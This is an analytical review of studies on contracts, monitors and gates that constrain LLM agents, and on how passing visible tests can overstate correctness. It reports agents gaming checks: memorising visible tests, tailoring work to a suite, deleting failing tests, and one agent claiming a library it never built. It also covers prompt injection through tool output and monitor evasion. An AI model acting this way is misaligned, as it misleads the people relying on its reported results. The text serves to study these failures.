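The comparison is between two whole systems. Agents under SpecHarness received feedback from the validators while they worked and could repair their mistakes, while the bare agents got neither the feedback nor the extra chances. The official tests scored the finished work whether or not SpecHarness had accepted it, so rejecting a wrong file could not by itself raise the pass rate. The rise must therefore come largely from control over actions, feedback and repair.

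The fall in accepted but wrong runs bears more directly on who should decide, but the baseline makes some fall almost inevitable. Li and colleagues count every bare run as accepted, so any gate that rejects some wrong runs will lower the number, and a gate that rejected every run would reduce it to zero.

The baseline figures also don't fully fit that rule. If every bare run was accepted, the share accepted but wrong should equal the failure rate. It does for three models but not the other four. Kimi K3, for example, failed 39.1% of its tasks, yet 32.2% are listed as accepted but wrong. Applying the rule consistently would raise the baseline average from 32.8% to 38.9% and make SpecHarness's improvement larger.

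A comparison with other methods, which Li and colleagues adapted to the same tasks, is more informative. All of them used GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Method | When it intervenes | Passed official tests | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare agent | Never | 71.3% | 28.7% |
| Agentic Rubrics | Reviews the work after the run | 74.7% | 23.0% |
| VeriMAP | Checks the work when the agent asks to finish | 79.3% | 20.7% |
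| AgentSpec | Restricts actions during the run | 78.2% | 24.1% |
| SpecHarness | During the run and at the end | 85.1% | 6.9% |

VeriMAP also uses a verifier to decide whether to accept the agent's claim. Its two figures add up to exactly 100%, so every run that failed the official tests had been accepted. Moving the decision outside the agent is therefore not enough, because the verifier also has to check the right things.

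AgentSpec's two figures add up to 102.3%. They cannot total more than 100%, because a run cannot both pass the official tests and be wrong, so at least one figure must be an error or use a different definition.

Li and colleagues also ran ablations, in which they removed one part of SpecHarness at a time. The same problem affects the most relevant of these. The last column gives the share of the bare agent's successes that each version preserved.

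| Version | Passed official tests | Accepted but wrong | Successes preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SpecHarness | 85.1% | 6.9% | 96.8% |
| No control over actions | 80.5% | 11.5% | 95.2% |
| No checks on effects | 78.2% | 16.1% | 93.5% |
| No official record of results | 81.6% | 25.3% | 98.4% |
| No qualification of validators | 79.3% | 5.7% | 90.3% |
| No requirements from skills | 77.0% | 14.9% | 91.9% |

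Removing the official record is the closest thing to a direct test of the State Authority Principle, and it appears to do the most damage. But the published figures, 81.6% of runs passing and 25.3% accepted but wrong, add up to 106.9%, so they can't both be right. If the pass rate is right, at most 18.4% of the runs can have been accepted but wrong. That would still be the worst result in the column, so the conclusion may survive. The versions also differed in how much computation they used and in the course their runs took, and Li and colleagues say they have not isolated the effect of the record.

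The version in the qualification row, which let any validator block, accepted fewer wrong runs than the full system. Its error rate was low partly because it also rejected good work, losing almost a tenth of the tasks that the bare agent had solved.

### The failures that remained

Across the seven models, 164 of 609 runs under SpecHarness still failed the official tests. Of these, 35 failed on something outside the enforced requirements, and in 28 the official tests conflicted with SpecHarness's own checks. The other 101 had an unresolved requirement, a validator that failed or was unavailable, or no attempts left.

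Under its rule for finishing, SpecHarness should have refused all 101 of those runs, leaving at most 63 wrong runs that it could have accepted. But the rates for the individual models add up to 78 accepted but wrong runs. Either the categories are imprecise, or SpecHarness accepted at least 15 runs in violation of its own rule.

Even if the rule worked perfectly, it would cover only requirements that the compiler could find in the text and a validator could observe. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) states a similar condition for a deterministic verifier that recomputes an agent's results from recorded evidence. The verifier's guarantee assumes that the contract states what completion was meant to require and that the software collecting the evidence records it faithfully.

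### Decisions instead of files

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on GuideBench, which has 1,042 tasks about applying written guidelines. In one, a customer asks to cancel a booking, and the guideline requires the agent to cancel it and confirm the cancellation. The model must pick the answer that matches the guideline.

On GuideBench, the average pass rate rose from 86.2% to 91.3%, and accepted but wrong answers fell from 13.8% to 6.9%. Here the baseline's rate of accepted but wrong answers does match its failure rate for all seven models. The gain over other methods was smaller. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecHarness passed 95.1%, while SatLM, which hands the rules to an external solver, passed 92.3%. GuideBench involves no actions on files or other systems, so blocking actions can't explain the improvement. This suggests that checking answers against explicit rules helps by itself.

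### Prompt rules, filters and contracts in a business setting

A smaller study comes closer to isolating the effect of enforcement, because it holds the model fixed and changes only the software between the model and the reader. Ahn and Kim (2026), in *From Prompts to Contracts*, built a system that writes investment briefings about companies in five Korean corporate groups. Ordinary code selects the approved facts, the model only phrases them, and ordinary code then checks the answer. The answer must not recommend buying or selling, or reveal internal records. If it fails the checks, the system fills in a template with the same facts, without using a language model.

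They first tested whether their validators could fail anything. They took one valid case and made seven copies, each with a single fault, such as a missing source, the wrong company or a link replaced with the text "not-a-valid-url". The original passed, and the right validator caught the fault in all seven copies. This rules out validators that always pass, but the faults were blatant.

Then they ran Claude Sonnet 4 on 40 questions, three times each, under three arrangements. Ten of the questions were traps that asked for a recommendation or for internal records. The prompt contained the rules in every case.

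| Arrangement | Violations that reached the reader | Ordinary questions refused | Trap questions refused | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks with a template as backup | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 of 120 |
| Rules in the prompt only | 30 | 0 | 0 | 120 of 120 |
| Separate filter | 0 | 4 | 28 | 88 of 120 |

The model broke the rules in all 30 runs of the trap questions when the prompt was the only safeguard. Checks in code stopped every violation. In the 90 runs of ordinary questions, the model broke no rules even without the checks, so they helped only when a user pushed for a forbidden answer.

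The comparison with the filter is weaker evidence on whether an outside program should decide, since the filter is also an outside program. It lost usable answers because it could only pass, edit or refuse a reply, while the full system had a safe replacement ready. Ahn and Kim wrote the filter themselves to represent filter products. It refused four ordinary questions, too few to be statistically significant. Most of the lost answers were to trap questions, for which some businesses would accept a refusal.

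A separate experiment swapped in three models, including Claude Sonnet 4, for 270 runs on the ordinary questions. No recommendation or internal record reached the reader in any run, but 72 runs failed other checks because the answer lacked a required source reference or part of the required structure. The system recorded these failures but did not produce a good answer in those runs.

These checks confirmed that each required fact in the briefings came from an approved record, but not that the fact was true. If someone had entered a company's revenue incorrectly in that record, the briefing would have passed with the wrong figure and a working link to its source.

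## The case for formal contracts

People can read a validator written in ordinary code and test it on prepared cases, but working out what it guarantees about every run an agent might produce is much harder. Supporters of formal contracts therefore write the conditions in logic. A program can then analyze them before the agent acts, for example to check whether a planned series of actions could break a rule or whether two rules contradict each other.

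### Rules over whole sequences of actions

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name for agents that act through tools. The system uses two kinds of specification. A tool contract gives the precondition and postcondition of a single tool. For example, a payment tool's contract may require a positive amount and guarantee that the tool returns a confirmation number. A policy specification covers the trace, the ordered record of all tool calls with their inputs and results.

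One of the airline rules allows an agent to cancel a reservation only after looking it up:

∀c : cancel. ∃c′ : lookup. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.id = c.id

In words, every call to the cancellation tool comes after a call to the lookup tool with the same reservation number.

| Trace | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|
| Look up RES123, cancel RES123 | Yes |
| Cancel RES123, look up RES123 | No, the lookup came too late |
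| Look up RES456, cancel RES123 | No, the agent looked up another reservation |
| Look up RES123 | Yes, because the agent cancelled nothing |

The rule restricts cancellations but never requires one, so an agent that does nothing complies with it. The rule also doesn't check what the lookup returned. Two further rules add checks on the booking. One requires a separate tool to have confirmed that the passenger has not yet flown any of the flights. The other requires the booking to be less than about a day old, in business class, or insured, unless the airline cancelled the flight.

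Before the agent acts, a language model writes a plan as a small program with branches but no loops. Soteria passes the plan to Dafny, a tool that proves statements about programs automatically. The verifier keeps a formula that describes everything known at each point in the plan. A tool call adds the tool's postcondition to the formula, and a branch adds the branch's condition. Dafny must show that the formula implies the precondition of the next tool and that the plan can always continue. To check the policy rules, the encoding adds a log of calls that exists only for the proof, and each rule must hold for that log wherever the plan can end.

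Suppose a plan looks up the reservation and cancels it if it was booked no more than 24 hours ago. The lookup rule holds, but the log contains no check for flown flights, so Soteria cannot prove the rule that requires one. It rejects the plan before any tool has run and reports the failed rule to the model, which can retry up to eight times. If no version passes in full, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan.

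A run that follows a fully verified plan obeys every rule, as long as the tools satisfy their contracts. But the agent can depart from the plan, so a monitor checks each proposed call against the trace so far and blocks any that would break a rule. After each call, the monitor checks the tool's postcondition. If the postcondition doesn't hold, the run stops, because the proof relied on a false description of the tool.

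Some rules require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. A monitor can't enforce such a rule by blocking a call, because the agent might still read the file. Soteria checks that the plan includes the follow-up, and when the task ends it checks for required actions that are still undone.

### How much the proofs contributed

He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a retailer and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks that use many tools. They wrote 98 rules with a language model's help and checked them by hand, which took a few hours for each of the three sets. No run under Soteria broke a rule. Claude Opus 4.6 under Soteria completed 88.0% of the airline tasks and 90.4% of the retail tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% and 46.5% under the best rival methods.

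The absence of violations is unsurprising, because the monitor enforces the same rules that the evaluation checks. He and colleagues also corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The perfect score therefore shows that the monitor works, but it is weak evidence that the rules match the company's policy.

They also added the parts of Soteria one at a time on the airline tasks. Success here means completing the task without a violation.

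| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: success | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without proof | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| With proof | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| With reusable sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| With the monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

A proof of the plan alone removed only three violations for each model, since the agent could still ignore the plan. Most of the improvement came from adding the monitor. No version had the monitor without a plan, so the table doesn't show how much the plan helps once a monitor is in place. The closest comparison is AgentSpec, which checks translated versions of the same rules during the run. Over five runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

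Enforcement can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. On Toolathlon, Opus completed 30.2% of tasks without any safeguard, counting runs that broke the rules, and 18.6% under Soteria. Only 11.6% of the runs without a safeguard both completed the task and followed the rules.

### Assumptions, guarantees and changing verdicts

Soteria's rules apply to the agent whatever its environment does. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which makes the agent's duties depend on its environment. Each contract has an assumption A about the environment and a guarantee G that the agent must meet while A holds. For example, A may be that a policy service supplies valid authorizations, and G that no refund exceeds the authorized limit. Both are formulas in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually",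 "next" and "until" to ordinary logic.

During a run, each contract has one of three verdicts:

- **Idle** means that the assumption has failed permanently, so the agent owes nothing under this contract.
- **Fail** means that the guarantee has failed permanently and the assumption has not.
- **Active** covers everything else, including duties that the agent has yet to perform.

A formula has failed permanently if no continuation of the run could make it true. A contract might require approval before any refund, limit each refund to $42 and require the agent to send a confirmation at some point after each refund.

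| Event | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent obtains approval | Active |
| The agent proposes a refund of $50 | Fail |
| ContrAgent blocks the refund and removes it from the trace | Active |
| The agent refunds $40 | Active, with a confirmation outstanding |
| The session ends without a confirmation | Fail |

If the policy service had returned an invalid authorization, the verdict would have become idle. This separation helps an operator tell whether to repair the agent or the service.

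ContrAgent can apply the same contracts to a live run or a recording. Xiao and colleagues prove that the two uses agree if the assumption holds and every violation of the guarantee becomes certain during the run. The refund limit meets this condition, but the duty to confirm does not, because an agent can still send the confirmation until the session ends. The theorem uses the exact definition of a permanent failure, whereas the software simplifies the remaining formula after each event and may recognise a failure only some time after it became inevitable.

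Writing the rules in logic also lets ContrAgent compare them with one another before the agent runs. For example, ContrAgent reports a conflict if one contract allows at most five calls to a tool and another requires more than seven.

In a live test, gemini-2.5-flash worked on 40 tasks in each of seven customer-service domains. A written procedure permitted some of the requests and forbade others.

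| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With the weaker gemini-2.5-flash-lite, the prompt's protection fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. ContrAgent's completion rate fell from 90% to 68% because enforcement cannot make the agent better at the job.

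The contracts did less well on recorded runs. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe runs by 23 models on the same benchmark, and the contracts caught 75.1% of them. When they corrected every error in the most influential of the basic facts that the contracts read, the rate rose only to 75.4%. They attribute the remaining misses to hazards that the contracts do not cover. For gemini-2.5-flash itself, the contracts caught 54.7% of 95 unsafe recordings. This is hard to reconcile with 98% in the live test, unless the live tasks involved hazards that the contracts cover better.

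Another test used recorded attacks in which someone hides instructions in the text a tool returns. With GPT-4o, ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed only one fewer ordinary task. But ContrAgent's list of legitimate recipients and targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, and a real deployment would have no such list. A version with contracts learned from attack recordings let through 0.79% of attacks, but Xiao and colleagues tested it on the same attacks it had learned from.

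The choice of rules can also largely determine a result. In recordings of Claude 3.7 on customer-service tasks, 97% to 99% of the runs that reached the right outcome broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. When Xiao and colleagues dropped that rule, the share of tasks completed in all four attempts without a violation rose from zero to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains.

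### Properties of every execution

Chang and Geng (2026), in *Mnemosyne*, prove properties of the harness that hold whatever the model does. In their design, every model output is a proposal. A gate checks it against a set of executable constraints and the current state. If the proposal passes, the gate adds it to a permanent log, which is the only record the system treats as true.

The running example is a family's Thanksgiving plan. The father's flight is late, so a model reschedules the afternoon. The new plan uses the off-peak driving time for a journey that now falls in rush hour, and it leaves out picking up the grandmother. An ordinary database would accept this plan because it is well formed, but the gate rejects it if C includes realistic travel times and a rule against dropping commitments.

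| Property | What holds in every execution | What the proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| Authority separation | No proposal that violates C enters the log, however incompetent or dishonest its source | Only the gate can write to the log |
| Serial equivalence | Simultaneous proposals have the same effect as proposals handled one at a time | Every proposal declares everything it might conflict over |
| Evidence preservation | A repair cannot clear an alarm merely by removing the evidence for it | The gate requires either proof under C that the fault is gone or continued access to the evidence |
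| Obligation containment | A stored obligation can prompt a proposal but cannot change the record itself | Obligations start and become active only through the gate |

The first property is that a log is valid if only valid changes enter it. Chang and Geng describe this theorem as deliberately simple, and it states the principle that Li and colleagues applied in SpecHarness. Evidence preservation is more distinctive. A coding agent can delete a failing test, and a gate that checked only the remaining tests would accept the repair.

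All four theorems assume that C is correct and that nothing can bypass the gate. Chang and Geng have regression tests for the second assumption but no proof that their Python code satisfies it. They also state that the guarantee does not cover anything C omits.

Chang and Geng tried to break the gate in their experiments. In one, an ordinary repair agent accepted 20 repairs that destroyed their own evidence, while Mnemosyne rejected all 20 and accepted all 8 valid repairs. They also ran a small test on Temporal, a commercial-grade workflow engine, with one valid repair and three harmful ones. Temporal accepted all four with conventional checks, but only the valid one once the gate was added. Chang and Geng note that application code could supply the missing rules, so the test compares two sets of rules more than two engines.

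The gate also checked 40 proposals, taken from four sets of live model responses, for repairing a plan disrupted while in progress. It admitted 24 and rejected 16, and no invalid change entered the log. Validity was defined by the declared constraints, so the result again confirms that the gate enforced them but does not test the constraints themselves. On a matched database workload, the extra checks reduced throughput by 5.2% to 6.6%.

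### Satisfaction with a stated probability

A gate can block a forbidden payment, but many contracts also include conditions on tone or confidence that a model will sometimes fail to meet. One solution is to specify how often the contract must hold. Leoveanu-Condrei (2025) attached preconditions and postconditions to single model calls, and *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) extends the idea to whole sessions.

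His contracts divide constraints into hard ones, which the agent must never break, and soft ones, which it may break briefly. They also specify recovery actions. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies a contract over a session of T steps if both of these statements are true:

- With probability at least p, every hard constraint holds at every step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints that hold drops below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

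For example, with p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, at least 95% of sessions must have no hard violation. In at least 95% of sessions, the agent must recover within three steps whenever more than a tenth of the soft constraints fail.

Bhardwaj then derives a bound on the value of recovery. Let q be the probability that the agent complies at a given step and r the probability that it recovers after a violation. If steps are independent, then

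P(no violation in T steps) = q^T

P(every violation is repaired) ≥ 1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r)

For q = 0.99, r = 0.95 and T = 100, the first probability is about 37% and the second is at least 95%. The second also counts sessions in which the agent violated the contract and later repaired the violation. Later repair is acceptable if the violation was an informal reply, but it doesn't help if the agent has sent money to the wrong account.

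A language model's errors are often correlated, because one misreading can affect many steps. The second formula still holds in that case, because it adds up the chance of an unrepaired violation at each step, and that sum is an upper limit on the total risk whether or not the steps are independent. The first formula holds only if they are independent. If all the violations fell in the same 1% of sessions, the other 99% would have none, and recovery would help far less than the comparison suggests.

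Correlation between a mistake and its repair is more dangerous. An agent that broke a constraint because it misunderstood it may misunderstand it again when it tries to recover, which lowers the recovery rate r. In this example T(1 − q) is 1, so the guaranteed probability equals r. Bhardwaj reports recovery rates from 17% to 100%, depending on the model, so the guaranteed probability could be anywhere in that range.

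He also models drift, the gradual departure of an agent's actions from those in a reference session:

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here D is the amount of drift, α the rate at which it grows without correction, γ the strength of the correction and σ dW random noise. In the long run, D averages α/γ, so doubling the strength of the correction halves the average drift. The mathematics is standard, but it applies to an agent only if its drift follows this equation. The equation assumes that the noise consists of small, independent disturbances, but a model that misreads an instruction may jump to the wrong behaviour and stay there.

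Bhardwaj multiplies the success rates of agents that run in sequence, which assumes that they fail independently. If five agents each succeed 95% of the time and the four handovers between them each work 98% of the time, the whole chain succeeds in at least 71% of runs. He warns that this may be too optimistic if the agents share a model. Without assuming independence, the failure rates add up to 33%, so the chain still succeeds in at least 67% of runs. If the agents tend to fail on the same runs, the chain succeeds more often than the product suggests. Shared errors do the most harm when one agent is meant to catch another's mistakes.

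The experiments covered 1,980 sessions with seven models. Agents with contracts complied with the hard constraints 88% to 100% of the time, and their average drift stayed below 0.27. The monitor detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed because they had no monitor. When He and colleagues compared Bhardwaj's method with Soteria on the airline tasks, 52% to 90% of runs using Bhardwaj's method had no violations, depending on the model. For two of the four models, this was a lower share than with no safeguard. The result may partly reflect how they set up the method.

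### Proofs against weak specifications

Soteria's plans are programs written by a model, so their success rate shows how often a model can write code that passes formal verification. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 attempts, nearly half of them on the first try. Without a library of verified sub-plans, it succeeded in 38 of 60. The rate for general software could be much lower, because these plans are short, typically 8 to 11 steps, and contain no loops, which are among the hardest parts of ordinary programs to verify.

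A proof can also succeed because the specification is too weak, as with the square-root contract that accepted 0 as the root of 0.0001. The airline rules have a similar weakness. In one run without safeguards, an agent upgraded a reservation to business class in order to cancel it, which He and colleagues call a workaround that the policy does not permit. The agent broke the rules partly because it never checked for flown flights. But none of the 24 airline rules, as printed in abbreviated form, forbids an agent to pay for the upgrade with a card on file, look up the reservation again, confirm that the passenger has not flown and then cancel. A plan that contained this sequence could therefore pass the proof.

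The rules on compensation have a smaller gap. The policy allows $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The printed formula accepts either amount, and another rule requires only that the flight was cancelled or delayed. An agent could therefore pay two passengers a total of $200 for a delay that entitles them to $100.

A specification can also be vacuous, meaning it holds for a reason unrelated to the program's behaviour. If a tool's postcondition stated that a fee was both zero and positive, no real result could satisfy it. A verifier could then prove anything about the steps after that call, because any statement follows from a contradiction. Soteria guards against this by checking that every intermediate step of a plan is reachable. ContrAgent checks that each assumption can be satisfied by some environment and each contract by some agent. These checks find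 conditions that nothing can satisfy, but they cannot detect conditions that allow too many bad runs.

### Where the risk goes

Critics object that a proof only moves the risk, because someone still has to turn the policy into formulas and describe how the tools behave, and the proof won't catch an error in either. The experiments support this. He and colleagues had to correct their rules after seeing results, and about a quarter of the unsafe recordings passed ContrAgent's contracts because the contracts did not cover them. A model of the environment can also be wrong. If the tool that checks for flown flights reads an outdated database, an agent can satisfy every formula and still cancel a used ticket.

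Advocates of formal contracts argue that mistakes are easier to find in formal rules than in an agent's runs. A reviewer can compare 24 airline rules with the written policy clause by clause, as He and colleagues did, but nobody can review every run in advance. The rules stay the same when the company changes models, and a correction applies to all later runs. Software can search the rules for contradictions and test some assumptions as the agent works, as Soteria does when it stops a run because a tool has broken its postcondition. Formal rules depend on someone's reading of the policy, but so do ordinary tests, and a formula at least makes that reading explicit.

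This reply is convincing for rules about order, identity and amounts, where a company already has a written policy and the trace contains the relevant facts. It is much weaker when the requirement depends on meaning or is missing from the text, as the shop owner's requirement about Monday weeks may have been. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their contracts cannot be used to judge harm in free-form text.

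## The case that passing tests is not correctness

A contract can use an outside program to determine whether the work is acceptable, and can state some of its rules in formal logic, but most jobs still end when a set of tests passes. Sceptics question how strongly a pass supports correctness when the agent has been working to pass those tests.

The argument starts from Dijkstra's point that tests cover only a finite part of the specification. If a programmer never sees the tests, and they are a fair sample of the specification, the programmer's mistakes will fall in both the tested and untested parts, so the share of tests that pass is a reasonable estimate of how much of the program works. An agent in a repair loop, however, learns which tests failed and revises its work until they pass. It gets no report of mistakes elsewhere, so a program with a perfect score can still contain them, and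 the score no longer shows whether the program is correct.

Suppose a program must handle 1,000 cases, and the tests cover 50 of them. The first version handles 800 cases correctly, including 40 of the 50 tested. An agent could raise the test score from 80% to 100% in two ways. If it patches the ten failing cases one by one, the program handles only 810 of the 1,000 cases, or 81%. If it traces each failure to a different fault that also affected 19 untested cases, the ten repairs make all 1,000 correct.

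Luo and colleagues' finding that a pass on an agent's own checks is weak evidence holds on other benchmarks too. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents add features to a program in stages. The hidden tests passed in 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, and in 45.2% of those that ended with one of its own tests failing. Weak tests could explain much of this, but patches also fail when the agent runs the right tests. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs by the model Qwen3.6-27B. In about half of them, the agent's first passing test came from the file or module that holds the hidden tests, yet 28% of the patches from those runs failed the hidden tests.

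### Honest failure and deliberate fitting

When a program passes its tests but fails on other cases, the agent may have tried to implement the whole specification but written a solution that did not generalize. Alternatively, it may have deliberately fitted the program to the tests, as with the version of roots.py that looked up its answers. A more capable model may avoid the first kind of failure, but deliberate fitting calls for tests that the agent can neither see nor predict.

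It is often hard to tell which of these happened. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which plants loopholes in environments to see whether agents use them, acknowledges that intent is not always clear. An agent may open a file out of curiosity, and a weaker model may trigger a loophole by accident.

### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a good score on visible tests can mislead. The benchmark has 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification, starter code and a suite of visible tests that it can run while it works. Each visible test covers one feature, and a held-out suite tests those features in combination.

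In the database task, for example, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter groups. A held-out test may require all three in one query. The specification says that users will combine features in this way, and Zhao and colleagues say that the held-out tests add no new requirements. For each task, they also supply a reference program that passes both the visible and the held-out tests, so every task is possible.

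They define the gap as

Δ = s_val − s_test

where s_val is the share of visible tests passed and s_test the share of held-out tests passed. One database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 percentage points.

The study covered about 2,000 runs with the coding tools Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, the last with several models. An outer program repeatedly prompted the tool for revisions under one of three search strategies. It either continued from the latest version, kept the version with the best visible score, or explored several branches and extended the best one.

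Nearly all the agents came close to a perfect visible score, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had held-out scores roughly 43 to 48 points below its visible scores under all three strategies. This gap tended to be larger for models with lower scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, but even the strongest models had some gap.

The gap also grew with the size of the job. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the gap's 90th percentile, which only a tenth of runs exceed, and found that it rises by about 27 points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But the fit has an R² of only 0.21, so size accounts for about a fifth of the variation and would predict the gap on a particular job poorly. The longest tasks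 also include compilers and a kernel, which are hard for reasons besides length.

More search did not reliably close the gap between visible and held-out scores. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the worst gaps often widened as the search went on. For example, in one run on the C compiler task, the agent first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later it wrote a program that had memorized the visible tests. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search's selection rule made it the final result because it had the higher visible score. A harness that chooses its checkpoint by visible score alone could also select a program like this.

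An earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues reprint in their appendix, found a similar trend when agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The gap between success on the measured task and success on the real one grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. The study counted a run as reward hacking if the small program got faster but a full training job that used it did not. This can also happen without any cheating, if the small program takes up little of the job's running time.

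### What the gap measures

Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking, a term that usually means raising a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. Yet a gap can arise without any fitting to the tests. Suppose each feature of a program works in 95% of its uses, and faults in different features are independent. A test of one feature passes 95% of the time, but a test that needs four features passes only

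0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

of the time. The gap is about 14 points, simply because the held-out tests are harder.

Much of SpecBench's own evidence fits this explanation. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. The most common problem, which they write is not deliberate reward hacking, was that the agent had built each feature separately, with no shared record of the data the features needed to exchange. The larger gaps of weaker models also suggest that many agents could not combine the features.

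Another experiment added combined tests to the visible suite, which gave agents a direct reason to make the features work together. On the database task the gap fell from 35 to 9 points, but on the C compiler it rose by 25, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. If agents had only lacked an incentive, the gap should have fallen on most tasks. (The database task has just 11 held-out tests, so its improvement amounts to about three tests.)

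The clearest case is a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 built under human supervision for another project. Its developers used a different test suite, so they cannot have fitted it to SpecBench's visible tests, yet it still had a gap of 14.5 points.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database with separately built features | 100% | 35% | 65 |
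| C compiler, early version | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| C compiler, version the search selected | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| C compiler from another project | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

Almost all of that compiler's failures came from accepting invalid programs. The suite its developers used contains only valid programs, so nothing had exposed the fault. In SpecBench's held-out suite for this task, 61 of the 299 tests use invalid programs, while the visible tests cover ordinary language features. Part of the gap on this task therefore reflects behaviour that the visible tests don't cover.

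A third suite, made up of new tests of single features, would help to separate the causes:

Δ = (visible − new single-feature) + (new single-feature − combined)

The first difference would show how closely the program fits the particular tests the agent saw, and the second how much harder the combined tests are. SpecBench has no such suite, but *AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents build and improve other agents, comes close to the first comparison. When the coding agents optimized an existing agent, the version they selected gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and only 1.8 on the held-out ones. Harder tests can't explain that gap, because both sets of cases come from the same pool. Some of it may be luck, since the version with the best visible score is often one that happened to do well on those cases. But in 14 of the 25 optimization runs, the researchers found that the coding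 agents had tailored their work to the visible cases.

Whatever its cause, SpecBench's gap shows how much someone who relies on the visible score will overestimate performance on the held-out tests. The database that scored 100% fails about two thirds of the combined queries, whether or not the agent meant to mislead its owner. The gap is much weaker evidence about the agent's motives or about what would fix the problem.

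A small gap does not mean that a program is good, either. A program that does nothing fails both suites and has a gap of zero, so readers need to consider the held-out score alongside the gap. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that Dijkstra's limit applies to the held-out tests too.

### Hidden tests and feedback

An obvious reply is to hide the deciding tests from the agent. *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) did this for programs that control machines. Agents wrote software for a small controller, which ran in simulation with equipment such as a tank or heating chamber. In the main setting, an agent could build the software, write its own tests and run simulations before submitting. A hidden evaluator then judged the result and returned no details.

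The simplest task shows why the agent's own tests may not be enough. The controller must switch a pump on when the tank's level is below 30, switch it off when the level is above 80, and leave it as it was in between. An agent that tests only levels of 25 and 85 could approve a controller that always switches the pump off at 50. The hidden evaluator also checks the middle range. This is fair because the task description states the rule, and García-Carrasco and colleagues require every hidden check to match a requirement the agent can read.

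They compared four kinds of feedback on seven models and five tasks, with three repetitions. The totals below are for all seven models combined.

| Setting | Feedback from the hidden evaluator | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| One blind attempt, without the testing tools | None | 37 of 105 |
| Own tests, then one submission | None | 39 of 105 |
| Repeated submissions | Pass or fail | 48 of 105 |
| Repeated submissions | Details of the failures | 56 of 105 |

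In the main setting, the evaluator rejected much of the work that agents had judged ready. Excluding the smallest model, which rarely submitted anything, 39 of 90 runs passed. GPT-5.4 passed 14 of its 15 runs, so a hidden evaluator doesn't always reveal a large shortfall.

The higher totals in the last two rows are harder to interpret because the same hidden tests guided the revisions and graded the result. The extra passes may be real repairs, fitting to the tests, or both, and distinguishing these would require another suite that played no part in the revisions. Each model also had only 15 runs in each setting, too few to reliably detect differences much smaller than 45 points. The main setting allowed one submission, but one small model averaged 12.7 hidden evaluations per run, which is hard to reconcile with that limit.

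A hidden test loses its value when the agent receives its results, even if the agent never sees its code. The agent uses each result to decide whether to keep a version or change it, so the version that finally passes was chosen partly using that test. If the results include test names, the agent also learns which behaviour the suite covers.

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) describes an experiment that showed this. In 18 runs, agents running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had to rebuild a data table for web pages as a reusable library. A suite of 222 tests ran against a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In six runs the agents had no access to the suite, and their libraries passed 148 to 189 tests. In the other twelve they could run the suite as they worked, but saw only each test's name and whether it had passed.

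Eleven of those twelve runs used the suite, and all of them passed 221 or 222 tests. But in seven, the demonstration page did some of the tested work itself, and the corresponding part of the library was unused or missing. One run had no library, although the agent reported building the components. When Ma and colleagues disabled the unused parts of the other libraries, the scores stayed the same.

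Feedback did not have this effect in the remaining four runs, all with Claude Opus 4.7. In those runs, the demonstration page used the library and passed all 222 tests, and the libraries were more complete than in the runs without feedback. The experiment shows that an agent can get a near-perfect hidden score without delivering the product, but it covers only one task, so it can't show how common the problem is.

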